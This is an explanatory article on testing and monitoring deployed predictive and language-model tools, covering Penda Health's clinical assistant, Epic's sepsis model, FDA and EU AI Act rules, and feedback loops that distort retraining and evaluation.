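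The January 2025 version checked every visit automatically. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore ran the check whenever the clinician finished a part of the record and moved on.

Testing showed that when a clinician dismissed a red alert, the software treated the click as a sign that the clinician had finished typing the section. It then checked the unfinished text, which could produce another red alert. Engineers changed the software so that dismissing an alert no longer started a new check.

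Penda set the alert levels mainly by putting worked examples in the prompt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, had to produce a red alert. Missing details of the patient's history had set off too many red alerts, so Penda made that rule more lenient. It also added a yellow signal for moderate concerns, which clinicians could open or ignore. It added a green tick because, without one, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

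Penda gave the assistant to half of its clinicians on 30 January and kept adjusting it during February. Staff who watched clinicians in every clinic found that answers came back too late to be useful when so many people used the tool at once, a problem that earlier testing had missed. Engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds. A trial in one clinic might not have revealed the delay, but a silent run in all 15 probably would have, before anyone relied on the alerts.

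Repairing the system while it was in use carried real risk. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in that first month. The assistant had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the display did not yet show red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### How clinicians' responses changed

To track whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda counted the visits "left in red", where the assistant's last verdict on some part of the visit was still red. The assistant also ran for the other half of the clinicians without showing them alerts, as a comparison group. At first the left-in-red rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference.

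From 1 March, Penda worked on changing how staff used the software, as well as the software itself. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician was shown their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues' rates. Penda also persuaded clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it, since an alert about a prescription is of little use once the patient has the medicine.

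The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the assistant also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the assistant's first verdict on at least one part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The coaching did not have a lasting effect on the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, who improved for a while and then slipped back.

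A falling alert count is evidence of improvement only if the alerts track real errors. Korom and colleagues checked the alerts against doctors' ratings. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red verdict on treatment and in 34% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests and scans, the error rates were nearly the same (29% for red and 31% for green), so a drop in those alerts would be weak evidence of fewer errors.

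### The error rates and what the design cannot rule out

For the main results, 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. From March to mid-April, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

| Reduction in errors with the assistant | February | March to mid-April | 95% confidence interval, March to mid-April |
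|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Penda had in effect randomised clinicians within each clinic, so differences between clinics are an unlikely explanation, and adjusting for clinic barely changed the figures for diagnosis and treatment. The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), but random disagreement tends to shrink a difference between groups rather than create one.

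A more serious doubt is whether care improved as much as the records did. The doctors judged only what the clinicians had written, and the assistant prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the group with the assistant, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician could clear some alerts by adding a sentence to the note without treating the patient differently. Language models that rated the same kind of record found that treatment errors fell by 19–22%, a larger drop than the doctors found. One possible explanation, which Korom and colleagues raise, is that clinicians had partly learned to write notes that language models rate well.

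The doctors' standard was also strict. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that these high starting rates and an unusual measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

Patients did not clearly benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the assistant did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients by phone. The calls may also be a poor measure of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere.

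Visits also took longer with the assistant, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Some of the improvement may come from clinicians spending longer on each patient, although Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors with the assistant even among visits of the same length. A clinic that sees a fifth fewer patients per hour may also have longer queues.

The study cannot show which change helped. Korom and colleagues conclude that the results required both a design that suited the clinic's work and active coaching. But the coaching started just after engineers had made the tool faster and improved its prompts, when clinicians already had a month's practice, and no group had the improved tool without the coaching. Chance could also account for the apparent gains between the two periods, which by the usual approximation are about 1.3 standard errors for diagnosis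 and 1.8 for treatment. To learn whether coaching is worth its cost, Penda could have coached a random half of the clinicians who had the assistant.

OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, paid for the study, selected the rating doctors and took part in the analysis. Different researchers led the later randomised trial at Penda, which followed patients more closely but could not determine whether the assistant improves their health.

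### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient's apparent risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test in which the AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.50 of random guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* quotes figures showing that, in admitted patients, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right.

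The evaluators traced the problem partly to the labels, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers called this definition imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals. The inputs were also a problem, because the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

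Researchers can expose this fault by discarding every score calculated after doctors began to act. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% with all scores included, 63% with only those from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only those from before they ordered a blood culture. These appear to be AUROC values, so 53% is close to guessing. The model had largely been identifying sepsis that doctors already suspected.

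The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis and a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic told Becker's (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development began in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the work by itself.

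*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. With both set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one. This reduced false alarms from 6–13 per correct alert to 3–7.

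| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no usable score existed | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last two rows show the drawback of narrowing the range of cases a system covers. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases caught from 60% to about half. The alert did not help these patients, though staff may already have recognised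 sepsis in many of them.

An Epic spokesperson, quoted by Vaidya, cited this study as independent validation of a model with built-in tools for handling differences between hospitals. But all four health systems had retrained the model locally, so the study cannot show how much retraining helped. Differences between hospitals also remained large.

The original fault may not be entirely gone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Discarding scores from after doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC of 0.89, a clear improvement on the old version. Discarding scores from after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75, so the model may still draw on some of the doctors' suspicions. However, a different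 measure of accuracy rose in the same test, which makes the fall harder to interpret.

Their result also depends on the reference standard. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Any comparison of two versions therefore has to use the same definition for both.

A hospital that silences repeat alerts to reduce false alarms should test the silencing rule along with the model, because the rule can also suppress correct alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend such silencing, for example for eight hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this with a copy of a sepsis model that had no local training. When they judged each patient by the highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86. When they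 judged the scores hour by hour, as staff experience them, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which then silences the later, correct alert. The simulation may overstate the harm, because a nurse who saw the early alert might still be watching the patient.

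A revision also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still had the old one.

### Change control plans in the United States

A medical device normally needs clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, and a significant change can require a new application. This protects patients from untested changes, but it can delay fixing a known fault. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specified future changes when it gets permission for the original device.

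The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For example, a manufacturer might ask to retrain an X-ray model each year without changing its purpose. The plan would state which new images the manufacturer will use, how it will keep the test images separate, what accuracy each version must reach for each patient group, and what it will do if a version fails.

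If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes can still require a new submission in some circumstances. The plan therefore suits foreseeable repairs, such as a new threshold or more training data. It is less useful for unexpected faults, the kind that field trials most often uncover.

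Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use such plans between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities.

### Testing and monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act includes many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. Article 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers test these systems in real conditions before they go on the market. The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority and get its approval, which can be tacit if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed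 consent and can withdraw, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

These conditions protect participants but limit what a test can detect. Six months is enough for the benefits agency's silent trial, but many outcomes take longer to appear. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse. If applicants with irregular income refuse more often, the test will include too few of the people the software most often treats wrongly.

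Once a high-risk system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for the most serious. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. As with the FDA's plans, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

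Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's obligations for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The monitoring duties should therefore start to matter for most providers on those dates, but an organisation can already demand the same data from its supplier by contract.

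### When a change calls for a new trial

Each change to the system makes the trial evidence a little less relevant, because the trial tested an earlier version. Repeating the trial after every prompt edit would be impractical, but running the new version on stored trial cases, as the Swedish mammography team plans to do, can often show how much the change could matter.

Suppose a trial at the benefits agency found that showing flags to caseworkers reduced missed mistakes by 20 per 1,000 applications. A new version gives a different output for 6 of every 1,000 applications in the trial. The benefit would then be between 14 per 1,000, if all 6 changes led to a missed mistake, and 26, if all 6 prevented one. The flags are worthwhile anywhere in that range, and the agency can rely on expert review of the changed cases. If the new version changes 50 outputs per 1,000, the benefit could be anywhere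 from −30 to +70, and the agency can no longer tell from the old trial whether the flags help.

Each new version should be compared with the version tested in the trial, not the previous version, because small changes can add up. Ten updates that each change 6 outputs per 1,000 could together change up to 60 per 1,000.

The calculation assumes that caseworkers respond to an unchanged flag as they did before, and that current applications resemble those in the trial. A new display, many more alerts or a new group of users breaks the first assumption even if the model stays the same. Most of Penda's changes were of this kind, since they altered when clinicians saw advice and how they felt about ignoring it. Penda therefore needed to compare clinicians with and without the alerts, and running the assistant silently for half of them made that easy.

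How much evidence a change needs also depends on the harm it could cause. A hospital might accept expert review alone for a change to the wording of appointment reminders, but not for a change to how the system decides which patients receive urgent treatment.

By these tests, Epic's second version needs its own trial. It uses a new model, a new definition of sepsis and new thresholds, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether it saves lives. If the hospitals still using the first version switched in random order, researchers could compare sepsis deaths at hospitals that had switched with deaths at those still waiting.

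## When the system's own decisions distort the evidence

An organisation that retrains its software on recent cases usually uses cases that the software has already influenced. Doctors treat the patients a model warns them about, and inspectors find problems at the addresses a model sends them to. Retraining on such data creates a self-reinforcing loop, and using it to evaluate the system can make a useful model look bad or a harmful one look good.

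### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose 100 patients a month arrive at a hospital with a certain blood marker, and 40 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care. The hospital's model estimates each patient's risk at 40% and sends an alert whenever the risk is above 30%. Doctors treat all 100, and only 20 deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on that month's data.

| Version of the model | Risk it gives | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
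|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| After one retraining | 20% | No | 40 |
| After two retrainings | 40% | Yes | 20 |

The retrained model has correctly learned that 20% of these patients deteriorate, but the rate was that low only because of the alerts. Once the alerts stop, the number who deteriorate returns to 40.

The alerts look worse even before anyone retrains the model. Under ordinary care, 60 of the 100 would have been false alarms, but with treatment, 80 appear to be. Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models could become "victims of their own success" in this way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) adds that the models whose alerts lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy. In a simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive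 Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The measured share of correct alerts was then about 65% too low, although the model had not changed.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining with records from 130,000 patients at two US hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. They assumed that doctors who acted on its correct warnings would prevent some deaths, so after each period they changed those records to "survived" and retrained the model. When doctors prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%.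 The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

Some of that loss may come from Vaid and colleagues' other assumption, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk would die of neglect, however many deaths the warnings prevented. If some patients who look low-risk die, a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must send many more alerts. This could explain why raising the share of deaths prevented from 5% to 50% increased the average loss of specificity only from 20% to 31%.

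One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and preventing those injuries also prevented some deaths. A model then trained on the resulting records to predict death had 8% to 15% lower specificity than it would otherwise have had. The models in these simulations are simple by current standards, but a stronger one would have the same problem because it comes from the records.

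### Predictions that make themselves true

If doctors withhold treatment when a model gives a patient a bad prognosis, the model can appear more accurate as patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients. The hospital reserves it for those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited do not get it.

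The table compares an invented version of this example with the hospital alerts. It assumes 100 patients in each group and that 10 of the patients without the blood marker deteriorate.

| | Alerts | Rationed radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes in the high-risk group | fall from 40 to 20 | rise from 60 to 80 |
| Bad outcomes in the low-risk group | stay at 10 | stay at 40 |
| AUROC | falls from 0.70 to 0.60 | rises from 0.60 to 0.71 |

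A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would withdraw the helpful model and keep the one that causes deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simplified setting, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. Even in this setting, the same rise in AUROC can indicate benefit or harm, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

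They also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the actual outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed those outcomes and so was useless for treatment decisions. Perfect calibration after release is therefore a bad sign for a model that is supposed to change treatment, though not for one that forecasts bed demand, which can help managers without changing what happens to any patient. Joshi and colleagues accordingly argue that predetermined change control plans should track a system's effect on patients' outcomes as well as its accuracy.

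Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without it, and the retrained model puts the chance of survival for such patients at 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of these patients, the hospital's records won't show it.

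### Sending inspectors where they found something before

A system that sends inspectors to places with many past findings will collect more findings there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, one police officer covers two areas, and the department wants to divide the officer's visits in proportion to crime.

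1. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, which represent the crimes on record.
2. Each morning, the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to that area.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of visits is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area will end up with more than 90% of them. If police used to patrol A more heavily and the urn therefore starts with 80 red balls and 20 black ones, A's share will probably stay close to 80%, because the officer never goes to B often enough to correct the old record.

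If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get about 52% of the visits. But Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually get all of them. When B has 60% of the balls, for example, it receives about 62% of the new ones, so its share keeps growing.

This shift can take a very long time, however. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the officer would have to record about 14,000 crimes before B's share reached 60%, which would take more than 350 years at one visit a day. An imbalance inherited from past patrols matters more in practice than such a small difference in crime rates. The shift is faster when the difference is larger or the software forgets old records. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, 1% of the balls disappeared each day. Within 1,000 days, the neighbourhood with the most recorded crime was receiving practically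 all the visits, although its correct share was 57%.

Crimes that residents report are less affected, because they don't depend on where the officer went. If reports and the officer's own findings count equally, the formula in the paper gives that neighbourhood about 60% of visits instead of 57%. This calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by drawing a second ball after each finding and adding a new ball only if the two colours differ. The more often the officer visits an area, the larger the share of its findings the department discards. Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B and finds a crime on 10% of the visits to each. The raw record has 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping a tenth of the findings from A and nine-tenths of those from B leaves 9 for each area, which matches their equal crime rates.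 The department could instead keep every finding and divide each area's count by its chance of a visit, as in a stratified review. That gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B.

The researchers also applied the correction to the data going into PredPol, a commercial system for predicting crime. In simulations, its predictions then centred on the right values but were still noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in both areas. If they record minor drug offences in one area and ignore them in the other, the weighted figures will still be wrong.

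Random inspections, which give every area the same chance of a visit, make weighting unnecessary, but inspectors then spend time in places where they expect to find little. About 60 random visits to each area would usually be enough to tell a crime rate of 10% from one of 30%, but telling 10% from 11% would take almost 15,000 visits to each.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the data that arise when an organisation uses model θ, and let Risk be the model's average error on some set of data. A model θₛ is stable if:

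θₛ = the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

If a model fits the data that arise during its use at least as well as any other model would, retraining on those data gives the same model again. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that such data cannot refute the claim that the model is the best available.

The hospital's alert model is unstable because retraining switches it between 40% and 20%. The ECMO model can be stable in two ways. Suppose 40% of the transplant patients would survive with ECMO and none without it.

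| Predicted survival | Treatment | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | ECMO | 40% |
| 0% | No ECMO | 0% |

Each model's prediction is correct while the hospital acts on it, and retraining would change neither prediction. But with the second model, 40 in every 100 patients die unnecessarily.

A stable score can also lead to too little treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If a score of 30% prompts milder treatment that lowers the risk to 30%, retraining will produce the same score, and the patient will never get the full treatment.

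The theory also defines an optimal model, which has the lowest error on the data that arise from its own use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a model can be stable without being optimal, and vice versa. But even an optimal model may be bad for patients if "risk" means prediction error. In the ECMO example, the prediction of 0% is never wrong because every patient then dies, while a prediction of 40% leaves uncertainty about who will survive. The model that predicts 0% would therefore count as better. To avoid this, developers have to include deaths in the quantity they minimise.

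Optimality is also hard to check. A later review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that data collected under one model generally don't show how another would have performed. Stability is much easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of continually updated learning methods converges to it, if a mixture of several models can count as stable. So if a model stops changing after many rounds of retraining, that is no evidence that it makes good decisions.

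### When reviewers' corrections become training labels

The loop can persist even with human review. Suppose caseworkers at the invented benefits agency check the 150 flagged applications from employees, 90 of which are in order. They see each flag, catch 60% of the wrong flags and uphold all the correct ones. The agency then retrains the software on their verdicts.

| | True state | Caseworkers' labels |
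|---|---|---|
| Flagged, contains a mistake | 60 | 96 |
| Flagged, in order | 90 | 54 |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 36% |

The reviewers' corrections are useful because they teach the software that 54 of its flags were wrong. But the reviewers accepted another 36 wrong flags, which teaches it that those were right. If the agency also labels every unflagged application as "in order", the software learns that it was right not to flag the 40 mistakes it missed. Collecting more labels of this kind won't solve the problem, because the wrong labels are concentrated where the software already errs and reviewers tend to believe it.

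The remedy is for caseworkers to label a random sample of applications, flagged and unflagged, without seeing the software's answer. Developers should store these labels separately and use them at least for testing. The labels take a long time to produce because the caseworker has to decide each case from the beginning. At 20 minutes a file, 500 labels would take about 170 hours.

The agency can find out whether it needs to pay for this by randomly splitting a batch of flagged applications in half. One group of caseworkers labels the first half with the flags visible. Another group labels the second half with the flags hidden and the applications mixed in with ordinary files. If caseworkers label 36% of the first half and 60% of the second "in order", the flags are influencing the labels.

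### Recording the treatment

If a hospital records who received treatment and leaves those patients out when it retrains the model, the model can underestimate risk. Suppose 100 patients have the marker, doctors treat the 50 who look sickest, and 10 of the other 50 deteriorate. A model trained only on the untreated patients would learn a risk of 20%, although 40% of the whole group would deteriorate without treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using untreated patients as a substitute for a proper comparison group.

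Developers could instead add treatment to the model's inputs. But doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with danger and raise the predicted risk of people whom the treatment has made safer. Vaid and colleagues tried both approaches and found that neither fully restored the model's performance.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the model:

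true share of alerts that were right = observed share + (bad outcomes prevented by the model ÷ alerts)

In the example, 20 of 100 alerts appear to have been right. If the treatment is known to prevent 20 bad outcomes per 100 patients, and none of these patients would have received it without an alert, the true share is 20% + 20% = 40%. The correction worked well in the researchers' simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed the treatment prevented only 10 bad outcomes per 100 patients, it would calculate a true share of 30%, and a model retrained to match that figure would no longer send alerts.

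The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. It is therefore better suited to a hospital that responds to an alert with one well-studied drug than to a family doctor who might respond to a risk score in many ways.

### Withholding the score from a random group

A hold-out group is a random set of people whose scores the organisation does not show to decision-makers. People in the group receive ordinary care, and developers retrain the model on their outcomes. For example, the hospital might see 1,000 patients with the marker in a year and hold out 100 of them.

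| | Patients | Deteriorate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Held out | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A model retrained on the held-out patients learns the correct risk of 40% and keeps sending alerts. The comparison also shows that the alerts still help. But 20 of the held-out patients deteriorate because no alert was sent. This harm is real, though much smaller than the 200 additional deteriorations a year that would occur if retraining switched the alerts off.

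The hospital should first check whether it needs to retrain the model. If the risk without treatment is still 40%, it can keep the original model with no loss of accuracy and no hold-out group. Holding people out is worthwhile when drift is making the model less accurate, for example because the patients are getting older.

A hold-out group can also become less informative if doctors start to imitate the alerts when treating held-out patients. The bail trials had the same risk. Holding out whole wards would reduce this risk, but a few wards may not represent the rest.

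### How large the hold-out group should be

If the group is too small, the retrained model will be inaccurate for everyone else. If it is too large, many people go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total harm as:

total harm = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the total number of people, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average harm to someone without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to someone whose score comes from a model trained on n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but by less and less.

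The researchers applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the model every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per version. The best size for the held-out group was about 10,300 (90% confidence interval 8,100 to 12,400), which is 2.6% of the total. On their figures, holding out that many women would lead to at most a few dozen extra cases, while the score would prevent several hundred. They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves as the held-out group grows.

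The exact group size matters little near the best value. A second method put the best size at 13,300 women, but the expected number of cases hardly differed (8,164 instead of 8,172). Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend making the group slightly too large rather than too small, because the harm can rise steeply as the group shrinks.

The best size for a hold-out group grows more slowly than the population. If the model's avoidable error halves whenever the training data double, a population four times as large needs a hold-out group only twice as large. Small organisations therefore have to hold out a larger share of people. By the same rule, a hospital with 4,000 pregnancies in five years would have to hold out about 1,000 women, or a quarter of them. Such hospitals would do better to share one hold-out group and retrain a common model, if their patients are similar enough.

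### When withholding a helpful score is wrong

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare the ethics of withholding two risk scores for some patients. SPARRA, a Scottish score, estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Withholding it probably does little harm, because the danger is not immediate and the score is one of many things a family doctor considers. Epic's sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes for people already in hospital, for whom a missed alert could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues consider withholding those alerts a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

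Their objection depends on the assumption that the alerts help. Epic's first version caught only a third of sepsis cases among admitted patients, so it was reasonable to doubt whether patients without its alerts would be worse off. A randomised comparison would have been easier to defend for that version than for one that had already been shown to help patients. Ansari and colleagues similarly argue that withholding a score becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on it as part of standard care.

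Consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model retrained only on volunteers may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Chislett and colleagues therefore think a hold-out group without individual consent can be justified if the predicted outcome poses no immediate serious danger and the patients are not in a vulnerable state. They warn that this could damage trust in the health service. A hospital could reduce that risk by announcing the policy and drawing a new group each time, so that nobody goes without a score for years.

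The ethical question is different at the benefits agency. If the agency hides an applicant's flag, the applicant avoids an investigation but could later have to repay an overpayment that the agency missed.

Where withholding a score would be too dangerous, a hospital can still collect some comparison data by introducing the score on different wards in random order. Researchers in Wales did something similar with a score for emergency admissions, which they introduced to primary care in randomised stages. A staged introduction provides a comparison group only until the last ward has the score. After that, the hospital must rely on the treatment records and the kind of correction that Ansari and colleagues propose, or keep the old model as long as its alerts still help patients.
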